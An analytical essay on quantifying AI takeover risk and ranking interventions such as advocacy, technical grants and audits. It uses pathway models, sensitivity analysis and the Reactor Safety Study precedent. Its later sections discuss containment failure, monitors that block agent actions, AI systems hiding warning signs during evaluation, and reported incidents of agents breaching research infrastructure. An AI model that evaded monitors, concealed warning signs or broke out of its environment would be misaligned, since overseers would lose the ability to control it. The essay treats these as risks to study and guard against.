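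| A | Strong international cooperation gives about 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead of 1–3 years for safety work |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of 2–9 months on preventing misalignment |
| D | A small team inside the company works on safety with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his figure for Plan D as about 45%, and considers that plan roughly today's situation. Moving from D to A would then cut the risk by 84%. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of the plan, and his figure for Plan A rose to about 19%. With that figure, the same move would cut the risk by 58%. Rodriguez and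 Cox, summarizing a podcast interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that the scenario is a proposal, not a prediction. It depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029.

These figures are one forecaster's tentative judgements, not the output of a pathway model, and they don't separate the steps that the international agreement would change. The essay relies on Greenblatt because of his record in forecasting AI capabilities, but that record is little evidence of how well he can forecast takeover. The estimate also changed a lot in under a year, from 7% to 19%.

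As with the law requiring confinement, getting a plan adopted may achieve less than these figures suggest. Governments would probably sign a strong agreement only if they already took the danger seriously, and companies might then be more careful even without one.

Credit for the cut is also hard to divide. The essay attributes it partly to the direct effect of political will and partly to the extra time an agreement would allow for technical work. If each cuts the risk by the same proportion, about 61%, then whichever is counted first takes the risk from 45% to 18%, a fall of 27 points, and the other takes it from 18% to 7%, a fall of 11. Advocates and researchers could each claim the 27 points, so a funder should compare proportional reductions in risk instead of points.

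Greenblatt and the essay accept similar numbers but recommend different things. Greenblatt's analysis favours advancing Plans C and D, with people inside AI companies in the central role. The essay wants far more advocacy, and objects that the framework treats political will as fixed when campaigners could change it. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's first figures and 0.26 on his later ones. Suppose that Plan D has a 50% chance and that research would cut the risk under it by a tenth, or 4.5 points. The research would then lower overall risk by 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 points. To match that, a campaign would have to make Plan A about 6 percentage points more likely on the first figures, or 9 on the later ones. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a campaign can achieve.

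Evidence on that point is thin. The essay cites experiments by Broockman and Kalla on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold ten-minute doorstep conversations. These shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect. The essay treats this as a reason to repeat the message many times and through many people, but the experiments tested members of the public, not ministers. It also reports that a single campaigner from the group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to sign a public statement, and that parliamentary hearings followed. That is encouraging, though nobody knows what would have happened without him. One estimate puts US AI governance at 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which makes advocacy the smaller field but doesn't show that it is the better investment. The estimate's author discloses that he runs an organisation of the kind he wants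 funders to support.

The overall level of risk matters again when a campaign can itself do harm. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that early regulation would lock in a bad framework. The essay attributes the disagreement mainly to his low estimate of the risk, and argues that if takeover is about 50% likely, doing nothing is far more dangerous. This holds for some harms. Suppose a law would cut the risk by a tenth, but its flaws would add a fixed 1 percentage point. If the risk is 45%, the law lowers it by 3.5 points on balance, and if the risk is 5%, the law raises it by half a point. The answer changes if the harm grows with the risk, perhaps because a bad framework would block a better one. If the early law cuts the risk by a tenth but blocks a law that would have cut it by a fifth, the early law is a mistake whether the risk is 45% or 5%.

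## Testing whether the ranking survives other assumptions

The rankings so far rest on numbers that are invented or disputed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' answers to a question about existential risk from AI with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% for the researchers, but only from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models. A foundation that asked language models instead of people would test its choice of intervention against far too narrow a range of risk estimates.

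Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's results change when its assumptions change. The foundation wants a choice from its model, so it should look for rank reversals, meaning changes of assumption that make a different intervention come out best. It can work in three steps:

1. Vary one number at a time over its plausible range.
2. Vary several numbers together.
3. Change the structure, by swapping gates and by adding missing pathways and side effects.

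A foundation that can fund only one option records, at each step, only the changes in assumptions that alter which option ranks first. It would not record a new assumption that doubles the risk but leaves the same option first.

### One number at a time

In the example of the five ASI projects, the campaign for a law narrowly beat the technical grant. It was expected to reduce risk by 1.05 points, compared with 0.82 for the grant.

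The table changes one input at a time. Most of the ranges are invented. The range for each project's risk corresponds to a total risk of about 5% to 70%, from the median to the 95th percentile of the researchers' answers.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | The grant comes first if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's effect on the chance that the law passes | 4 points | 1–8 points | below 3.1 points |
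| Grant's chance of success | 10% | 5–20% | above 12.8% |
| Law's cut in each project's risk | 50% | 20–70% | below 41% |
| Each project's risk | 0.20 | 0.01–0.21 | (never) |

A modest change to the campaign's effect, the grant's chance of success or the strength of the law puts the grant first. Changing the size of the risk, which people argue about most, never changes the ranking, although the two options are almost equal when the risk is 0.01.

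This affects where the foundation should look for better evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests using sensitivity analysis to find the parameter whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper bound on the risk. That is good advice for someone deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release, but in this example it would lead the foundation to study each project's risk, the only input in the table that cannot change its decision.

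The last column gives break-even values, which are more useful than the ranges. Someone who thinks the campaign would add only 2 points can see that the grant is better without rerunning the model or accepting anyone's range. Analysts in other fields routinely calculate break-even values. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) ranks 85 retired coal sites as places for fusion plants and calculates how much the weight on each criterion would have to change to swap any two sites. That takes 3,570 pairwise comparisons, though testing only whether the top site stays first would take 84.

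### Several numbers together

Varying one number at a time can make a ranking look more robust than it is. If the campaign adds 3.5 points instead of 4, it still ranks above the grant, by 0.92 to 0.82. If the grant's chance of success is 11.5% instead of 10%, the campaign still ranks higher, by 1.05 to 0.94. But if both changes are made, the grant ranks higher, by 0.94 to 0.92.

*Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) calls these one-way and n-way analysis. One-way analysis identifies the critical inputs, and n-way analysis shows how robust the overall result is. In the n-way analysis of these two inputs, the campaign is better if the points it adds come to more than 31% of the grant's chance of success.

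With more inputs, the usual method is to have a computer vary them all at random. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) does this 10,000 times in a case study, changing scores and weights by up to 10%, and finds that the top-ranked option generally stays first. It also reports that this option remains the best unless the weight on cost exceeds the combined weights on local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queues. Readers can judge whether such weights are reasonable, which they couldn't do if told only that the ranking is "generally stable".

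Variations of 10% would be far too small for ASI, where a reasonable range might span a factor of ten. With wide ranges, how often an option wins depends on which values the analyst decided to try. If the campaign might add 1, 4 or 7 points and the grant might succeed 5%, 10% or 15% of the time, the campaign wins in five of the nine combinations, but that does not make it 56% likely to be the better choice. The analyst should also vary linked inputs together, since drawing them independently lets errors cancel out, as happened in the bowtie study.

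### Changing the gate

Varying the numbers in a model won't reveal a mistake in its structure. Suppose safety measures fail with probability 0.6 before takeoff and, independently, 0.3 during takeoff. Option A cuts the first probability to 0.4, and option B cuts the second to 0.15. Barrett and Baum left open which gate joins these failures in ASI-PATH. With an AND gate, where catastrophe requires both failures, B gives the lower probability of catastrophe (0.09 versus 0.12), but with an OR gate, where either failure is enough, A does (0.58 versus 0.66).

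| | AND gate: either kind of measure is enough | OR gate: both kinds are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither option | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72 |
| Option A | 0.4 × 0.3 = **0.12** | 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = **0.58** |
| Option B | 0.6 × 0.15 = **0.09** | 1 − (0.4 × 0.85) = **0.66** |

With the same numbers, option B is better under an AND gate and option A is better under an OR gate. Under an AND gate, the better option is the one that cuts its probability of failure by the larger proportion. B halves its failure probability, while A cuts its by only a third. Under an OR gate, both kinds of measure have to work, so the better option is the one that raises its probability of success by the larger proportion. A raises its success probability by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, while B raises its by about a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.85.

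An analyst who assumed an AND gate and then varied the probabilities would have found nothing wrong. If A does 10% better than expected and B does 10% worse, their failure probabilities are 0.36 and 0.165, and B still gives the lower risk, at 0.099 compared with 0.108 for A.

If A cut the probability of failure before takeoff below 0.3, it would be the better option under either gate, and if A left that probability above about 0.51, B would be. The foundation needs to know which gate applies only if A would leave the probability between these values.

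The speed of takeoff can also reverse the ranking. A hard takeoff leaves no time for measures during takeoff, so they would fail with probability 1. Under an AND gate, the risk would then be 0.4 with A and 0.6 with B. If the original numbers describe only soft takeoffs, a 13% chance of a hard takeoff is enough to put A first, even if everyone agrees on the AND gate.

### What it is worth to find out

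Once a reversal turns up, the foundation can ask whether to pay for research that would settle the question. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012) presents this as one of the main uses of sensitivity analysis. In the gate example, suppose that the two gates are equally likely. The average risk is then

- **with option A:** (0.12 + 0.58) ÷ 2 = 0.35
- **with option B:** (0.09 + 0.66) ÷ 2 = 0.375

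The foundation should choose A. If it could learn the gate before choosing, it would pick B under an AND gate and A under an OR gate, for an average risk of (0.09 + 0.58) ÷ 2 = 0.335. Learning the gate first would therefore lower the average risk by 1.5 percentage points.

Barrett and Baum call this figure the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most that any study of the gate could be worth. The average risk is 0.45 if the foundation does nothing, and a $10 million grant for A lowers it by 10 points. With perfect information, the same sum would lower it by 11.5 points. If an option's effect is proportional to its cost, the study is worth funding only if it costs less than about $1.3 million of the $10 million. It also has to be quick, because if waiting for the answer weakened both options by more than 13%, the foundation would do better to fund A at once.

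Real studies provide imperfect information. For instance, researchers could give current AI models unsafe goals on purpose and see whether later training corrects those goals. Success would suggest that measures during takeoff can make up for failures before it, as an AND gate requires, but today's models might be a poor guide to an ASI.

Suppose a study identifies the right gate 80% of the time. If the result is AND, the foundation chooses B and faces an average risk of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.204. If the result is OR, the foundation chooses A and faces an average risk of 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.488. The two results are equally likely, so the overall risk is 0.346.

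| How often the study is right | Average risk | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.335 | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 0.341 | 0.95 points |
| 80% | 0.346 | 0.4 points |
| 70% | 0.350 | Nothing |

A study that is right 70% of the time would not help the foundation choose between A and B. Option B is the better choice only if the AND gate has a probability above 73%, and a result pointing to AND raises that probability only to 70%, so the foundation would fund A whatever the study found. Before paying for research, a funder should ask which result would change its decision, and whether the study is accurate enough for that result to do so.

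The value of perfect information also depends on the starting odds. It is 2.2 points if the probability of an AND gate is 73%, where the two options are equally good, but only 0.3 points if that probability is 10%. Information is worth little when the question is almost settled or the options barely depend on the answer.

Barrett and Baum also mention the value of including uncertainty, which is the loss from ignoring it. Suppose the AND gate has a probability of 60%. An analyst who assumes the more likely gate chooses B, with an average risk of 0.318. An analyst who averages over both gates chooses A, with an average risk of 0.304. Averaging therefore lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points and only requires running the model twice.

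### Pathways the model leaves out

A model can also rank options wrongly because it leaves something out. Suppose that option X cuts the risk in the model from 0.20 to 0.10, while option Y cuts it only to 0.15, so X looks twice as good. If the model omits an independent pathway that leads to catastrophe with probability 0.3, and Y cuts that probability to 0.2 while X doesn't change it, then Y reduces total risk more than X does.

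| | Risk in the model | Omitted pathway | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Option X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37 |
| Option Y | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32 |

Y wins even if it only cuts the missing pathway from 0.30 to just under 0.26.

The size of an omitted pathway matters less than whether the options affect it differently. If neither X nor Y affected it, X would stay ahead however dangerous the pathway was. If Y removed a third of its risk, Y would come first only if that risk was above 0.15. For each pathway it suspects is missing, the foundation should therefore ask which of its options would affect it, and can set the pathway aside if none would.

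Jackson and colleagues report that models built from a chosen set of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk, and that nobody has an objective test of when the set is large enough. They add that lower bounds are still useful for comparing interventions. This is often true, but the model in this example gives a correct lower bound and still ranks the interventions incorrectly.

ASI-PATH includes spare branches for anything not listed. An analyst can give these branches a probability, but the ranking depends on how much each intervention would reduce the risk from them, which is hard to estimate for a pathway nobody has described.

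Some omissions are known. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits existential risk into two terms:

existential risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without the specified catastrophe)

Here *p* is the probability of a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent loss. The last term includes gradual disempowerment, meaning a slow loss of human control, so an analyst who models only takeoff leaves out much of it. In the X and Y example, X might be better confinement, which would do little about gradual disempowerment. Y might be audits that also track how much authority companies hand over to AI systems.

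The foundation could look for omissions it hasn't noticed in its model by borrowing from assumption-based planning, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe in the paper discussed below. Planners using this method identify the load-bearing assumptions, which are those the plan can't succeed without. For a technical grant, one such assumption is that the developers who matter will adopt the result. An analyst who writes this down is likely to notice that the model has no step for adoption.

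### Side effects

An intervention can also have side effects, and a fairly small one can move it out of first place. Suppose that some of the five projects move to places where the law in the first example doesn't apply, take fewer precautions there, and so have a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

| Projects that move | Total risk if the law passes | Campaign's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 1.05 points |
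| One | 0.54 | 0.53 points |
| Two | 0.64 | 0.12 points |
| Three | 0.72 | −0.20 points |

The grant's expected benefit is still 0.82 points, so the grant ranks first if even one project leaves. This is true even if that project keeps its old risk of 0.2, because the campaign's benefit would fall to 0.79. The law does more harm than good only if three projects leave. People who argue about whether regulation would backfire are usually asking whether it would do more harm than good, but a foundation that could fund the grant instead has reason to do so after one departure. The same arithmetic applies to sabotage that drives projects into hiding.

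A race between developers can cancel out the benefit of a precaution. A developer that insists on a mathematical proof of safety before launch may have to launch later. Suppose that without the proof it has a 60% chance of launching first and a 0.2 risk of catastrophe if it does. Its rival's risk is 0.5, and only the first launch counts. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. With the proof, the developer's own risk falls to 0.05, but its chance of launching first falls to 40%. The total risk is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32, the same as before, even though the developer's own risk has fallen by three quarters. A funder who pays for work on such proofs should check how much delay they would cause.

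False confidence is harder to detect, because the intervention that causes it may work as planned. Developers might, for example, become overconfident after training an AI's goals during takeoff. Suppose research lowers the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.3, and containment fails with probability 0.3. The risk, which is the product of the two probabilities, falls from 0.12 to 0.09. But if developers trust the result and relax containment, so that it fails with probability 0.45, the risk rises to 0.135. In this example, the research does harm if overconfidence raises the probability of containment failure by more than a third, to above 0.4.

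Side effects can also be good. For example, developers in other countries might copy a method that a law requires, which would extend the law's reach. An analyst who lists only the harmful side effects will be biased towards doing nothing. It seems fairer to treat each side effect, good or bad, as another input with a break-even value, and to ask whether that value is plausible.

### Options that do acceptably across many models

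After these tests, the foundation may have a list of reversals but no agreed probabilities for the assumptions behind them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a report for the research organisation RAND, call this deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the parts of the system fit together, how likely different values of its variables are, or how to value the outcomes. For ASI, all three are unknown or disputed.

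Lempert and colleagues' method, robust decision making, aims for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best option under one forecast. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a possible future with a strategy. They propose a strategy, have a computer search for plausible futures in which it fails, then improve the strategy and search again. A future is plausible if no available information refutes it, and the analysts vary the structure of the model as well as its numbers. To show why many scenarios are needed, Lempert and colleagues cite predictions from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected a three-hour working day. Some of the forecasts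 were good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes how Robalino and Lempert applied it to climate policy. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of both. A search algorithm found 1,611 sets of parameter values to represent the full range, and they narrowed the parameters down to the five that mattered most for the decision. They judged each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The combined policy did best if it was at least moderately likely both that climate change would cause severe damage and that economic behaviour would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

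In the gate example, A's regret is 0.03 under an AND gate and 0 under an OR gate, while B's is 0 under an AND gate and 0.08 under an OR gate. A is the more robust choice because its worst-case regret is smaller. The foundation can conclude this without assigning a probability to either gate.

Analysts can also use the first round to invent better options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defences, where a first analysis might suggest new layouts for the walls. Similarly, the foundation could spend two thirds of its money on A and one third on B. If effects are proportional to spending, the worst regret falls from 0.03 to 0.027, but the average risk at even odds rises from 0.35 to 0.358.

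Robust strategies often adapt as information arrives. In the RAND report's test case, global sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust. The foundation could put half its money into A now and hold the rest until a study has identified the gate. If the study is perfect and costs nothing, the average risk is 0.346, which captures a quarter of the value of the information without delaying the first half of the work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators have the capacity to act early and scale up, with rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

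### Robustness when the stakes are extreme

The argument for robustness seems strongest when a mistake is permanent. A funder who backs the wrong cancer drug can learn from the failure and back another, but nobody would learn from an existential catastrophe. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that trying to maximize expected value can be self-deceptive under severe uncertainty. They propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. This can also help people with different forecasts agree on an action, which matters to a foundation that has to persuade legislators.

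No level of extinction risk is obviously low enough to serve as the threshold. Lowering the risk from 12% to 11% prevents as many expected deaths as lowering it from 2% to 1%, about 80 million among people alive today. A threshold can also make a reckless option look robust. Suppose there are three equally plausible models and two options.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
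| Narrow option | 9% | 9% | 40% | 19% |
| Broad option | 11% | 11% | 12% | 11% |

If the highest acceptable risk is 10%, the narrow option is acceptable in two models and the broad option in none. If the limit is 15%, the broad option is acceptable in all three. The ranking therefore depends on the limit chosen, and the rule does not take the 40% into account.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise another difficulty. To say that an option does well across a "wide" range of futures, the analyst needs some way to measure width, and that measure looks a lot like the probabilities the analyst was supposed to lack. An analyst who builds one model with an AND gate and nine variants with an OR gate will find that A has the lowest risk in nine models out of ten, simply because there are more OR variants. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may be answerable. To justify settling for an option that is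 good enough, they suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each future is like a voter, and the option with the most approvals wins. The analogy is attractive if the futures deserve equal votes, but it is hard to see why a far-fetched future should count as much as a likely one.

Minimizing the worst regret requires no threshold, but it gives far-fetched futures even more influence. Suppose that a pause in AI development lowers the risk by 5 points in 99 models and raises it by 20 points in one strange model. The worst regret is 20 points with the pause and 5 without it, so the rule favours not pausing, even though the pause lowers the risk by 4.75 points on average across the 100 models. Lempert and colleagues prefer to include too many futures rather than too few, and to remove an implausible one if it turns out to be pivotal,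 but this requires a judgement about probability.

Ranking options by regret can also produce what researchers on decisions with several criteria usually mean by "rank reversal". *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change in the ranking after a modification that should be irrelevant, such as adding another alternative. In the gate example, an added option D could abandon all measures before takeoff and put everything into measures during takeoff, making the failure probabilities 0.9 and 0.02. D has a risk of 0.018 under an AND gate and 0.90 under an OR gate, which at even odds is slightly worse than doing nothing. But because D does so well under an AND gate, adding it raises A's worst regret from 0.03 to 0.10, while B's stays at 0.08. B now looks more robust than A, even though nobody should fund D.

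For catastrophic risks, searching for futures in which an option fails is therefore more valuable than the rules for choosing afterwards. The RAND report also suggests asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, so that the choice depends less on their exact values. In the gate example, the foundation should fund A unless it thinks the AND gate is more than 73% likely. Board members whose estimates range from 20% to 70% can agree on A without settling the question. If some members say 60% and others 90%, their disagreement affects the decision, and an accurate study of the gate is probably a better use of the next million dollars than another round of estimates.

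## Checking the model against events and deciding when to rely on it

The foundation now has a ranking and a list of assumptions that would reverse it, but no evidence that the model is right. Flood modellers can check their forecasts against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for such records would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help people avoid the events that would validate them.

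Several years without a catastrophe do little to show which model is right. Suppose one model puts the risk of catastrophe over the next 30 years at 9%, another puts it at 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the period. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 96.9% under the first model and 99.7% under the second. Someone who initially gave each model a 50% probability of being right would still give the more pessimistic one 49.3% after those ten years. If a catastrophe did happen, people might not survive to correct the model.

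### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

The closest precedent is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, because an accident tested it within four years. The study, led by MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, analysed two American reactors and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors to the danger from meteorites.

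In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it considered the margins of error "greatly understated". It also thought the summary described the study poorly. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

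In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and a large part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, all of which played a part in the accident, contributed more to the risk.

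The accident also cast doubt on the study's estimate. American power reactors had by then run for very roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt in that time is 2% if the rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years, and 33% if it is one in 1,000. An accident was therefore about 17 times as likely at the higher rate, which is much stronger evidence than ten quiet years provide about ASI.

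An engineer who had used the study in 1976 to choose between stronger large pipes and better operator training would probably have chosen well, even if the study's overall probability was badly wrong. This is only limited support for using process models to compare options, because valves and pumps have failure records and nothing in ASI-PATH does. The study also described so many accident sequences that one of them was likely to resemble whatever happened.

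### What an analyst can check without a catastrophe

An analyst can still check parts of the model, starting with its predictions about nearer events. The earlier example was a current AI system breaking out of its test environment, and something like this happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI's models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

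How much this should change the foundation's estimates depends on how likely such an incident was under each competing view. Suppose an incident in 2026 had a probability of 0.8 under the view that containment will probably fail, and 0.4 under the view that containment mostly works. If the foundation thought the two views equally likely, it should now put 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 67% on the first. But a defender of the second view might reply that the incident was to be expected, because companies guard today's systems less carefully than they would guard an ASI. If the probability under that view had been 0.7, the foundation should put only 53% on the first. The reply would carry more weight if the defender had written it down before July.

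Barrett and Baum say that ASI-PATH can help people see which precursor events to monitor, but they do not list any. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) treats AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. One example is evaluation awareness, in which an AI recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

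Evaluation awareness makes a lack of warning signs less reassuring. In the earlier example of two takeoff theories, with yearly chances of a warning sign of 50% and 10%, a quiet year lowered the probability of the first from 50% to 36%. If the first theory also implies that the AI would hide half of the signs, a quiet year lowers its probability only to 45%. If the AI would hide four signs out of five, the probability stays at 50%.

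The analyst can also check whether the tree is complete by looking for each reported incident's place on it. If ten incidents all have a place, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not. The true chance is probably higher, because companies choose what to report and because the routes to a catastrophe may not resemble the routes to a minor incident. An incident with no place on the tree is more useful than one that fits, because it shows that something is missing.

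Jackson and colleagues also describe tests of a model's internal consistency. One uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which they could be added. In the earlier example of political will and extra time, whichever came first got credit for 27 points of risk reduction and the other got 11, so each has a Shapley value of 19. If the inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent, but it may still be wrong, since the ranking could be just as stable with the wrong gate.

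Experiments can test single steps in the model. Jackson and colleagues give the example of trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. The results can be compared with the risk model's estimate for that step. For ASI-PATH, researchers could plant misbehaving agents among ordinary ones and count how many the company's monitors miss. The count would provide a measured value for one number on the containment branch, although an ASI might be much better at avoiding detection than the planted agents.

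### ASI-PATH ten years on

Barrett and Baum expected to revise ASI-PATH and noted that it was wrong in the way all models are. Ten years later, several of its parts fit events well.

One of these is the self-improvement specialist, the route to a seed AI that starts from skill at coding and AI research. The leading systems of late 2026 partly fit this description, since they do a large share of the coding and research at the companies that build them, but people still set the direction. The 2016 paper also cites discussions of AIs that copy themselves and coordinate the copies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

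Barrett and Baum also mention a race between projects as a reason to launch early. In 2026 the companies discussed this race openly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and proposed a verifiable way for several laboratories in several countries to slow down together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic's chief executive wanted government regulation, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. ASI-PATH nevertheless has no node for the race, so the tree cannot show how an intervention would change it.

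Outside review is the other idea that has held up. The review boards described in 2016 resemble the audits that Illinois now requires and the evaluators that companies have begun to let in. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to its employees'. These developments show that others now think review is worthwhile, but it is too early to say whether it makes development safer.

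These successes are less impressive than they look, because Barrett and Baum took their routes from existing literature, listed many of them, and added a branch for anything else. Almost any seed AI would have fit somewhere on the tree. If they had given each route a probability in 2016, events could by now have shown whether the model was better than a guess.

Three other parts of the model fit poorly, and each affects the comparison of interventions.

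ASI-PATH models a single launch, in which a project creates a seed AI that then takes off. Companies in 2026 release one model after another and use unreleased models for their own research, so there may be no single moment to review. If a company deploys 12 systems in turn, each with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 22%.

| Review | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% |
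| Halves the risk of one system | 1 − (0.99 × 0.98¹¹) = 20.7% |
| Halves the risk of every system | 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4% |

A review board that examined only one launch would achieve less than a tenth of what continuous review would, but an analyst who modelled only one launch would miss the difference.

**Proof before launch.** ASI-PATH has a main branch for mathematical proof of safety. OpenAI's September report describes tests, monitoring and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but does not mention proof. In it, OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Suppose a grant would raise the chance that a proof method works from 10% to 30%. If 5% of developers would use the method, the grant would make one more developer in a hundred safe, on average. If half would use it, the grant would make ten more safe. So before assessing the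 mathematics, the foundation would need to ask which developers would wait for a proof.

In ASI-PATH, creating an ASI without containment counts as a failure. Companies now give their agents access to code, tools and internal systems because the agents are useless without it, and they try to catch bad actions as they happen. This is closer to what Barrett and Baum call enforcement by other AIs than to confinement. At Anthropic, according to Mint, a monitor checks every agent action on the internal platform before it is carried out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, at least 21,000 in total.

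That figure does not show how many dangerous actions got through. If every blocked action was dangerous, the monitor missed about 200 dangerous actions if it catches 99% of them, and about 21,000 if it catches half. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The Singapore report warns that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight when AI systems do most of it. An overseer built from a model similar to the agents it watches may also share their weaknesses.

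### How much AI research AI is doing

Self-improvement is the part of the pathway with the most new evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each published such evidence in September 2026.

Anthropic's index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between AI and people. None of the work had reached AL5.

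Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic does not claim that Claude can build its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for measuring AI's share of R&D work and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The trend is also hard to extrapolate, because a rise from 1% to 26% is almost five doublings in six months, and two more would take the index past 100%.

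OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

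None of these figures says how much faster research is going. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, gives a rough upper limit when AI speeds up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. The real effect could be larger than 1.35, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because someone has to check the results. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

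ASI-PATH cannot use a figure such as 26%, because in the model a seed AI either exists or does not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, makes the related criticism that Anthropic's argument leaves out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The review also cites evidence that answers to staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate, which is a reason to treat the companies' impressions of their own progress with caution.

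The probability of a seed AI cancels out of the comparison between alignment research and audits, so the 26% has little effect on that choice. It matters more for options whose value depends on when they take effect. Anyone who expects the index to keep climbing quickly has less reason to fund audits that begin in 2028 or research that takes ten years.

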